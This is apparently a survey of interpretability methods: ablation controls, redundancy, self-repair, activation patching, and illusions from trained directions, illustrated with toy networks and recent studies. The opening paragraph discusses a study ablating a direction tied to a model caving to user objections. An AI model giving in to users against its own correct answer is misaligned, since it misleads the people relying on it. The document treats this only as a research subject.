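The uncertainty estimate has to account for observations that are not independent. Aamir and Bin Adil ablated a direction linked to a model giving in when a user objects, and their data included several conversations about each question. Conversations about the same question tend to turn out alike, so they computed their intervals by resampling whole questions. For example, with five conversations per question and a correlation of 0.5 between conversations about the same question, the variance of an average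 is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be if all the conversations were independent.

They also ablated a direction that had failed their validation test, reasoning that if this changed behaviour too, the intervention must be disrupting the model in some general way. They concluded that only the validated direction had an effect, but removing it lowered the rate of giving in by only 2.7 points more than removing the failed one, with an interval of roughly −3 to +8. The failed direction also came from a smaller model, so this test cannot show how the larger model responds when an arbitrary direction is removed. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels, both in the larger model, would have made better controls.

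A paper that claims a network uses a structure should at least report how much more the network's own loss rises when that structure is ablated than under several control ablations in the same network. The controls should match the original ablation in the number and depth of components ablated and in the size of the change. The paper should give an interval for the excess rise that covers variation between inputs and between random seeds, and measure the excess on data not used to find the structure. It should also report the effect on a task that the ablation should not affect if the hypothesis is correct.

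## Does an unchanged loss mean the structure is unused?

If a single ablation leaves a language model's loss unchanged, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the structure that was removed. The loss can stay the same even when the model does use it, because another component carries the same information or because later layers behave differently once the structure is gone. Both happen often in language models.

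### Two units, either of which is enough

Network D has two units, each equal to the input x, which is −1 or +1 equally often. Its output is the sum of the two units, clipped to the range −1 to 1, and the correct output is x.

| Units set to zero | Sum | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2x | x | 0 |
| Unit 1 | x | x | 0 |
| Unit 2 | x | x | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When either of two units is enough for a task, someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither, although it cannot do the task with both removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination: an outcome has two causes that are each enough to produce it, so it doesn't depend on either one alone.

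The interaction between two ablations measures what the single tests miss:

interaction = ΔL(1,2) − ΔL(1) − ΔL(2)

ΔL(1,2) is the rise in loss from removing both components. For network D, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The interaction is zero when the two effects add up, and negative when the components form a chain. For example, if removing either link of a chain raises the loss by 1, and removing both also raises it by 1, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

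A positive interaction doesn't prove that either unit is enough by itself. If network D averaged its units instead of clipping their sum, zeroing one would give x/2 and an error of 0.25, while zeroing both would still give an error of 1. The interaction would be 0.5, even though zeroing either unit alone makes the network worse. It arises only because doubling the mistake quadruples the squared error.

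The replacement value matters here too. If a researcher gives unit 1 its value from the opposite input, the sum in network D is −x + x = 0, and the error is 1. A matched swap can reveal a duplicated unit that zeroing misses, because the swapped value counteracts the remaining unit's correct value, while a zero leaves it unopposed.

Testing every combination of components is infeasible in a large network, because n components form 2ⁿ sets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads is feasible, but pairwise tests can miss redundancy among three or more components. If network D had a third unit equal to x, removing any two units would still leave the error at 0, and every pair would have an interaction of 0.

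### Compensation by later layers

In network D, unit 2 has the same value whether or not unit 1 is present, so the redundancy exists before the ablation. In a deep network, a later component may also change its output in response to an ablation, which researchers call self-repair.

To measure self-repair in a transformer, they compare two effects on the logit of a particular word. The direct effect of a component is what its own output adds to that logit at the end of the network. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the component and let all later layers recompute. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

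self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

In one example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference, 0.3, so later processing makes up for 60% of the head's contribution.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured how later layers compensate for an ablated layer in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The study used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In one case, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than usual to the logit of the model's top answer. Late multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which often lower that logit, also lowered it less after an ablation. For ablations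 in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

An earlier study of GPT-2 suggested that models learn to compensate because dropout switches off random components during training. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as a general explanation, since DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout. They conjecture that ordinary training sometimes breaks a component by accident and so favours networks that can compensate, but did not test this.

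Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. The amount of repair varied much more than an average such as 70% might suggest. For the same head, later processing restored little of the effect on some words and more than all of it on others, so the model did better on those words without the head.

Some of this repair doesn't need any later component to respond. Before producing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by the new number, S′, enlarges everything that remains. Writing ΔDE for the change in the head's direct effect, and leaving other components fixed, Rushing and Nanda derive

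change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, instead of the −0.5 expected without rescaling. On the words where each head mattered most, rescaling offset about 30% of the head's direct effect on average, though this figure is rough.

Restoring a logit does not necessarily restore the loss. If the strongest wrong answer had a logit of 14 in this example, rescaling would raise that logit by 0.28 and the correct answer's by 0.30, so the gap between them would grow by only 0.02. The percentages in these studies are shares of a logit, and the share of the loss that the network avoids could be much smaller.

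### Backups and counterweights

Self-repair can also occur when a later component normally counteracts the one removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later unit responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found many such units in the last MLP layer, with different ones responding on different prompts. The small ablation effect is accurate in this case because the intact network gained only 0.3 from the head.

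Ahmad and colleagues, whose scale of doses puts different replacements on one line, argue that self-repair generally works like this. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two units in each model that accounted for 53–57% of its preference for the right verdict. They then varied the dose λ given to those units and measured the contribution E of 81 later directions:

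E(λ) = own + γλ

A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight. If own is 0 and γ is −2, then in the intact model, where the dose is 1, the direction lowers the score of the right verdict by 2. At a dose of 0 it contributes nothing, and at −1 it adds 2. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would see its contribution rise and might think a backup had switched on.

Ahmad and colleagues found that contributions changed nearly linearly with dose, and lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two others well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). A backup that switches on only after serious damage should instead show no response to small doses and then a jump. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion may not hold elsewhere, because they studied one task and chose directions that promote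 or suppress words such as "true" and "false". LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, but they were reversing a signal, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

Opposition between components also occurs without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven families of open-weight models. In five, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output pointed partly against that of the layer before, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output often pointed the same way as the removed output, especially early in the network. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, which does show self-repair, so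 this cannot be the only mechanism of self-repair.

Some components do behave more like backups. On the names task, three heads in GPT-2 small do most of the copying of the right name, and eight others take over if those three are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the other 141 heads by how much ablating each one mattered in the intact model. That ranking barely distinguished the eight backups from the rest (AUROC 0.60). Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew once the three main heads were gone raised the AUROC to 0.94. This growth is calculated with the interaction formula, treating the three main heads as one component, so it takes about as many tests as there are heads.

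The test favours the method somewhat, because researchers identified those backups by removing the main heads and looking for changes. Rushing and Nanda note that the backups also copy names in ordinary text, so they aren't simply spares. They suggest that several heads can do this job and that the first to do it marks it as done, so a later head does it if the first is removed. When they gave the backup heads the activations that the main heads normally receive, the backups began copying names. Against this account, they observed informally that induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so the problem may be worse for some kinds of component than for others.

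In a larger model, several mechanisms contributed to repair at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve earlier words, and measured 0.97 logits of repair. What the paper calls the backup response contributed 0.51 logits, and the rest came from LayerNorm and from heads that normally suppress copying. But the backup response is the net change in all the remaining heads and MLPs, so it could include counterweights that the paper did not classify separately.

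### Fifteen name features

Sparse features can also seem dispensable when researchers remove them. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small's activations at the last word of prompts from the names task. Some of its features were far more active when a particular name was the answer than when it was the wrong choice. Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where its name was the answer, but hardly affected other prompts.

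Munigety then removed the most selective features together:

| Features removed | Average logit difference | Prompts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task. It probably does, but this table is weak evidence for it. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, and each prompt has only one correct name, so removing fifteen features removes only one or a few that matter on any given prompt. The model also started with a margin of 3.71 logits, so it could lose 0.67 without changing its answer.

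The removal was also incomplete. The fifteen features explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole autoencoder, so the remaining features may still have encoded the name. A better test of redundancy would be to choose one name, remove every feature that helps predict it, and use only prompts where that name is the answer.

### Removing one unit or a whole direction

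If many units contribute to the same direction, removing any one of them may have little effect. Suppose 100 units each add 0.01 to the activation along one direction. Removing one unit takes away 1% of the signal, while projecting out the direction takes away all of it.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found something similar in a language model with 125 million parameters. A quarter of each MLP was made up of special units that compute combinations such as "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit in the first layer distinguished function words and punctuation from content words. Removing its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of loss used here). But removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a direction that tracks sentence boundaries,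 the ratio was 228.

These ratios are good evidence that the directions matter more than arbitrary ones, but they don't measure how much the directions matter. If ablating a random direction raises the loss by 0.00001 nats, 148 times that is only about 0.0015. The direction may also carry information from other units that is unrelated to the single unit Oskin started from. Showing that the feature is redundant across units would require jointly ablating the units that contribute most to it.

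Oskin ran a joint test on whole blocks. Removing the special units from one layer at a time raised the loss by a total of about 3.5 nats across the separate tests, while removing them from every layer at once raised it by 5.16. The difference of about 1.7 nats suggests redundancy between layers. But removing the same number of ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the joint effect was not specific to the special units.

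### When patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablation can give different answers about the same component even if no later layer compensates. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) explains why, using a model in which several components add to a score and the sign of the score determines the answer. Patching changes the score by the difference between a component's contributions on two inputs, while ablation changes it by the component's whole contribution on one input.

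Suppose three components each contribute 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, and everything else contributes 0.5 on either input. The score is 3.5 on A and −1 on B.

| Change on input B | Score | Answer changes? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | – |
| Patch one component from A | 0.5 | Yes |
| Ablate one component | −0.5 | No |
| Ablate all three | 0.5 | Yes |

A researcher who used only patching would call each component decisive, and one who ablated them singly would call each dispensable.

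Khemais looked for this disagreement in small transformers trained on a lookup task. Each prompt listed three pairs of symbols, then a marker and a symbol to look up. After one marker, the network had to look up the symbol as shown. After the other, it first had to undo a fixed substitution code. In one network, patching the first MLP's output between the two kinds of prompt changed the answer 85% of the time. Ablating the weights that produce this output still left 57% of answers correct.

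The two interventions give different results here, but even the ablation made 43% of the answers wrong. Khemais's ablations remove only the main directions that distinguish the two kinds of prompt, whereas the patch replaces the whole output. Some of the difference may therefore come from information that the ablation left behind.

A joint ablation can also produce a misleading null result. In another of these networks, removing one attention head made the network treat 93% of plain prompts as if they were coded, while it still answered 96.3% of coded prompts correctly. When Khemais also removed the MLP in the same layer, the network read 97.7% of coded prompts literally and answered 99.7% of plain prompts correctly. A researcher who tested only plain prompts would have seen a large effect from removing the head and almost none from removing both.

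### What each remedy can detect

Researchers can freeze later components at their values from the intact run while they ablate an earlier one. This stops the later components from compensating, but it doesn't help with redundancy that was already there. For example, if two components each add 1 to an output that cannot exceed 1, ablating the earlier one leaves the output at 1 even when the later one is frozen. Freezing does reveal the earlier component's effect in two other toy cases, versions of which McGrath and colleagues use. In one, a later component adds 1 only if the earlier one is missing. In the other, a later component subtracts whatever the earlier one adds.

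| Case | Intact output | Change when the first is ablated | Same, with the second frozen | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Counterweight | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Ablating only the first component has no effect in any of the three cases. Freezing reveals the backup but misses the duplicate. It also makes the component with a counterweight look important, even though the intact network gets no net benefit from it. Joint ablation finds both forms of redundancy if the researcher removes the right pair.

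Measuring a component's direct effect has much the same strengths and weaknesses as freezing everything after it. Both methods undervalue components that work through other components. For example, McGrath and colleagues found that early layers in Chinchilla had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Rushing and Nanda recommend two methods that interfere less with the rest of the network: freezing only LayerNorm, and replacing a component's output along one chosen route.

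In cumulative ablation, a researcher removes more and more components to see when performance collapses. If the components are ranked by the effect of ablating each one alone, backups will be near the end of the list, as they were in GPT-2 small. Recomputing the ranking after each removal would help find backups, but it would require many more tests. Each step also needs its own matched control.

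A researcher can remove a feature throughout the network without listing the components that carry it, either by projecting out its direction at every layer or by using a method such as LEACE. Linear erasure can miss a nonlinear copy of the feature, so a null result is less convincing if the network may store one. Erasure can also damage other information, which can produce an effect even when the network doesn't use the feature.

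### When a null result counts against use

A component is unused on a set of inputs if changing it never changes the output, whatever value the researcher gives it and whatever else they have already removed. Unit 1 in network B meets this standard because its output weight is zero, but unit 1 in network D does not, because removing it changes the output once unit 2 is gone. Nobody can check every combination in a large network, but sometimes the architecture guarantees that a component is unused, as when no remaining connection leads from it to the output.

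The strength of a null result depends on how likely the experiment was to find an effect if the network used the structure. Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that the network uses the structure, and the test correctly finds no effect for 95% of unused structures. If the test also misses 40% of used structures, a null result lowers the chance that the network uses this one only to about 30%. If it misses 5% of them, the chance falls to 5%.

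A researcher can estimate that miss rate by running the same ablation on structures the network is known to use, including some with known backups. The confidence interval also has to exclude any effect large enough to matter. An interval for ΔL from −0.05 to 0.05 rules out an effect of 0.2 but not one of 0.03. The outcome measure must also be specific enough, since a unit can matter greatly for one class and hardly at all on average, as Zhou and colleagues found.

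A null result on one kind of prompt also doesn't show that the structure is unused on another. When Munigety reworded the names task, the features remained active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. The effect of removing the feature for the name "Sid" fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Someone who had tested that feature only on the new wording would probably have dismissed it as unused.

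The phrase-boundary test in BERT gave a fairly convincing null result by these standards. Elazar and colleagues' procedure left no linearly readable copy of the phrase boundaries in the final layer, and only the word-prediction layer came afterwards, so the network had little opportunity to compensate. The same procedure had a large effect when it removed part of speech, which shows that it could detect use. The null result counts against the claim that BERT's last step uses phrase boundaries to predict a word it can already see. It provides little evidence about BERT's earlier layers, which may use phrase boundaries to build the activations that reach the last step.

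## What was the removed component doing?

If removing a component has a much larger effect than the controls, the network relies on that component, but the test doesn't show what the component does. Jonas and Kording made this point with a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles, and disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time. Each time, they checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two.

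Transistors form general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so no transistor is dedicated to one game. Suppose a transistor helps to carry a 1 when the chip adds large numbers, and only Donkey Kong adds large numbers while starting up. Removing the transistor then stops only Donkey Kong, and someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude that it was a "Donkey Kong transistor". The result would pass most of the controls for ablation, since it is repeatable and specific to one task, and removing a random transistor often does nothing. But it depends on which instructions the three games happen to use, and it doesn't show that the transistor helps with carrying.

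### What patching predicts

Activation patching can test a claim about what a component carries. Suppose the claim is that a component carries property P of the input. The researcher picks two inputs that differ only in P, and runs the network on one (the source) with the component's activation from the other (the donor). If f(P, Q) is the network's answer when the input has property P and everything else about it is Q, the prediction is

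answer on source (P, Q) with the component from donor (P′, Q) = f(P′, Q)

Ablation and patching are both interventions in Pearl's sense, but patching tests a much more specific prediction than "the network will get worse". It also needs a second test, in which the donor has the same P but differs in something else. If the component carries only P, the answer should stay the same. Without this test, the patching result could also mean that the component carries the finished answer.

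A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because of redundancy and self-repair.

### Extracting one digit

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, applied this test to a task whose solution is a short formula. They trained three small ten-layer transformers, identical except for their random seeds, to find one digit of a number. The input gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D, counted from the right starting at 0. The answer is

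⌊N ÷ Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 345, B = 10 and D = 1, the quotient is 34.5, which rounds down to 34. Dividing 34 by 10 leaves a remainder of 4, the tens digit. In base 16, the digit in the same position is 5, because 345 = 1 × 256 + 5 × 16 + 9. On combinations of numbers and bases held out from training, the networks averaged 99.83% accuracy.

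Going by the formula, a network might first compute Bᴰ, then the quotient, then the remainder. Linear probes seemed to confirm this. At the position of the token for D, R² was 1.00 for Bᴰ after the first layer (layer 0) and 0.96 for the quotient, rounded or not, after layer 2. For the final answer, R² peaked at 0.94 at an output position in the last layer. A linear function of the raw values of N, B and D gave an R² of only 0.50 for the quotient, so the raw values could not explain these scores.

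Probes on the same networks before training weakened the case, because some of them did nearly as well. Darade and Thorat measured how much of the remaining gap training had closed:

(R² trained − R² untrained) ÷ (1 − R² untrained)

Training closed 98% of the gap for Bᴰ at layer 0, but never more than about 33% on average for the quotients. The probing data may also have made high scores easier to get. The data included at most ten bases, so Bᴰ had no more than a hundred possible values, and the random split put examples with the same value in both the probe's training and test data.

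### Cutting the route and then swapping what it carries

Darade and Thorat next stopped the output positions from attending to the D token in some layers and changed nothing else.

| Layers blocked | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83 |
| 0 | 99.83 |
| 0–1 | 73.08 |
| 0–2 | 55.85 |
| 4–9 | 99.75 |
| 2–9 | 91.04 |
| 1–9 | 35.06 |
| All | 32.06 |

The route clearly matters, and layer 1 matters most. Attention in layer 1 reads the output of layer 0, but the quotient is easiest to decode after layer 2. This suggests that the output positions use something simpler than the quotient. However, the quotient could already be decoded fairly well in earlier layers, so the ablation doesn't show what the route carries. The 32% accuracy also doesn't show that some information about D still gets through. For 345 in base 10, the possible answers are 5, 4, 3 and, one place beyond the number, 0. A network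 that ignored D could get one in four right by always giving the same answer.

To find out what the route carries, they replaced the keys and values that the output positions received from the D token, in every layer, with those from a donor input. (Keys determine how much attention a token gets, and values are what it passes on.) The donor differed from the source in only one of N, B and D. The table shows what two hypotheses predict for an example source with N = 345, B = 10 and D = 1, whose answer is 4.

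| Change in the donor | Answer if the route carries the quotient | Answer if the route carries only D | Measured result over all test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 678 | 7 | 4 | Source's answer in 100% of cases |
| B = 16 | 1 | 4 | Source's answer in 100% of cases |
| D = 2 | 3 | 3 | Donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

The prediction of 1 assumes that the output positions still get the base from the source. The donor's quotient rounds down to 21, and 21 mod 10 is 1. Both hypotheses predict the same answer when only D changes, so the 99.84% result does not distinguish between them. The two null results do, because if the output positions used a quotient from the D token, changing N or B in the donor should have changed many answers, and it changed none.

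Patching layer 1 alone switched 67.63% of answers to the donor's (43% to 81% across the three networks), so the information about D arrives through several layers. A search for a smaller set of attention connections also found mostly separate routes for N, B and D, which met only at the output positions. The networks still got 93.40% of answers right with about a fifth of the connections the search considered.

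Darade and Thorat leave open the possibility that the networks compute the formula. They didn't work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, so a quotient could still be computed there. Their search finds a set of connections that is enough for the task, but other sets, including smaller ones, may also be enough. They treat their confidence intervals as describing three networks, not a wider population. Their result, that the D token's position contains a quotient but does not supply it to the output, is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

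### Does a later structure depend on an earlier one?

If a network computes in stages, removing an early result should prevent a later one from forming. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and called the pattern a causal handoff. Their prompts say that an event runs from month A to month B, and that this is the same length of time as from month C to a month the model has to supply. The model has to work out the interval B − A and add it to C, so for January, March and May, the answer is July.

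They separated the last token's activation into parts that depend on one month, on a pair of months, or on all three. The part for the pair A and B is

h(A, B) = average activation for that A and B − overall average − part for A alone − part for B alone

Suppose there are only two possible months, and an activation is 3 when A and B are the same and 5 when they differ. The overall average is 4, and so is the average for each value of A or B. The parts for A alone and B alone are therefore zero, and h(A, B) depends only on whether the months match, with a value of −1 if they do and +1 if they don't.

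In Llama, all three pairs had orderly structure that followed the difference between their months, but removing the part for B and C, or for C and A, hardly affected accuracy at any layer. Removing the part for A and B did the most damage around layers 15 to 17. Removing the three-month part became very damaging from about layer 18, where that part normally grows sharply and becomes organised by the answer.

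For the handoff test, Arora and colleagues removed the A–B part at layer 15, ran the remaining layers, and recalculated the three-month part at each one. The three-month part no longer grew or became organised at layer 18. Some organisation returned in later layers, but it stayed much smaller than normal. This is good evidence that the later structure depends on the earlier one, though they ran this test on only one model and only with months. Repeating the test with the B–C part removed would show whether losing *any* orderly structure at layer 15 has the same effect. That seems unlikely, since removing the B–C part barely affects the answers.

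The handoff shows dependence on the A–B part, and other tests show what that part represents. Changing it to represent an interval δ months longer shifted the model's preference towards the answer δ months later. Replacing it with the corresponding part from prompts about hours of the day usually restored some of the accuracy lost by removing it. If the part represented the particular months rather than the interval between them, this replacement should not have restored accuracy.

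### Patches that open a new route

Researchers often patch one direction instead of a whole component. For a direction u of length 1, the patched activation is

h + (u·(h′ − h))u

where h is the source activation and h′ the donor's. A popular way of finding u is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction so that patching along it produces the desired output.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed by activating a pathway the network does not normally use. In the paper's toy network, an input x produces three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3, which equals x. Only unit 3 contributes to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is zero for every input.

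Suppose the source has x = 1 and the donor has x = 5. Patching unit 1 alone, or unit 2 alone, leaves the output at 1. But patching along the direction halfway between them changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch switches on unit 2 because unit 1 differs between the source and the donor. Someone who saw only the output would think that this direction carried x.

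Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the names task, in which the model has to pick the name that appears only once. The model relies on a signal for which name came first. They trained directions to carry this signal and measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone, and a larger reduction means it has reversed.

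| What they patched | In the layer 8 MLP | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later weights" means the weights of the three attention heads that mainly use the signal. The residual stream direction passes both checks. The MLP direction fails both, and patching the whole MLP slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name. Even with random weights in place of the trained ones, this MLP contained a more effective direction, which is strong evidence that the trained weights weren't responsible for the effect.

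### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, deny that this is an illusion. They argue that a network's activations will normally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so a good direction may fail a test that removes that variation. They apply the test to unit 3 in the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. The part of unit 3's direction that the output weights respond to is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

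This calculation depends on leaving the vector at its length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. At that length the output does reach 5, but it also reaches 5 with the supposedly illusory direction. The toy network has one output, so only one direction remains after removing everything that doesn't affect the output, whichever direction the researcher started with. The test therefore cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions and more than one direction can remain.

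Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components normally share a signal like this one, and that three components with such an effect would together change the answer. The objection to a second experiment, on recalling facts, is stronger. For each pair of facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to replace one answer with the other, and tested it on the same pair. The training may have found a direction that only produces that answer, so Wu and colleagues want training on many facts and testing on new ones.

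The best evidence for an illusion is that patching the whole MLP does not move the answer the right way, even though it transfers everything the MLP has computed from the donor, including anything along the trained direction. The MLP may still carry the signal in two forms that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find it implausible, because similar directions should exist in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. Either way, the MLP's net contribution on normal inputs is not what the direction suggests. Researchers can guard against this mistake by reporting the whole-component patch beside the patch along a direction, and by repeating the search with random weights.

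### When training rewards a larger effect

Patching along a trained direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can do more than the whole. Let Δ be the change in activation from source to donor, and w the direction in which the output increases fastest. For small changes,

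effect of patching along u = (w·u)(u·Δ)

The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole patch, w·Δ. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole patch only if the others together push the output in the opposite direction.

For example, let Δ be (1, 0) and w be (1, 1). Patching everything and patching along Δ both have an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207 because it leaves out a perpendicular direction with an effect of −0.207, not because the halfway direction carries the property more cleanly than Δ. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching everything has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is the problem that Makelov and colleagues described.

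Training will find such directions if its objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, as cross-entropy does. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the desired answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 language models at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation is equivalent to replacing the whole input. The median DAS direction had 1.64 to 3.00 times the effect of replacing the input, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, so that it penalised any difference from the effect of replacing the input, the median direction came within 3.0% of that effect.

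Inside six smaller models, DAS also exceeded the whole patch at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect even though whole patches showed no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another location. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. Compared with the whole patch, even the good direction in GPT-2 had a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

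Testing on new examples, as Wu and colleagues recommend, does not solve this problem. On the names task with two names, the excess persisted with sentence templates that DAS had not been trained on. The excess comes from a geometric relationship that all the examples share, so it isn't ordinary overfitting. Comparing every trained direction with the whole patch at the same place is more useful. Changing the objective also helps, but if a direction was trained to have an effect of a certain size, that size can't count as evidence for the direction. Its content needs a separate test, such as one using donors that differ in other properties.

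Darade and Thorat's experiment avoids both problems because they trained no direction. They replaced everything the route carried with values from a real run.

### Several explanations that all pass

Even without a misleading direction, several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates, or 45,543 in total.

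They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps under patching. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

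This is partly because a researcher can label the same activations in different ways. Suppose a unit's activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if anything above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. An explanation using either label can be consistent with every value the unit takes.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations of sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These totals somewhat exaggerate the practical problem, because many of the explanations must overlap heavily in such small networks. XOR also has only four possible inputs (plus some noise), which leaves a lot of room for different explanations to fit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline stopped being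 significant after four gates. Still, less than 2% of the networks in the size experiment had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpreted sub-network.

Preferring the smallest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for the whole network and give causal grounds for leaving out any component. A claim about one route is also easier to defend than a claim about the complete algorithm. For example, patching can show that the D token's position does not supply a quotient to the output, even if many explanations of the remaining computation are still possible.

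They also point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. They think this accounts for much of the disagreement between Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues. A direction that reliably changes the answer is useful for control, even if the network normally gets its answer another way.

### How flexible may the translation be?

To compare an algorithm with a network, a researcher needs an alignment map, a rule that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. A threshold on a unit's activation is a very simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. With sufficiently flexible maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention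 accuracy on the names task, even though they cannot do the task.

Roughly speaking, if each input produces a different activation, a flexible map can identify the input from its activation and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After the researcher changes one of those variables, the map can look up an activation that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. A perfect score then shows only that such activations exist.

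The standard restriction is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. This rules out a lookup table, but it is justified only if networks store the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form. As of 2025, the paper reports no known nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. That may be partly because most methods search only for linear representations. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better fit.

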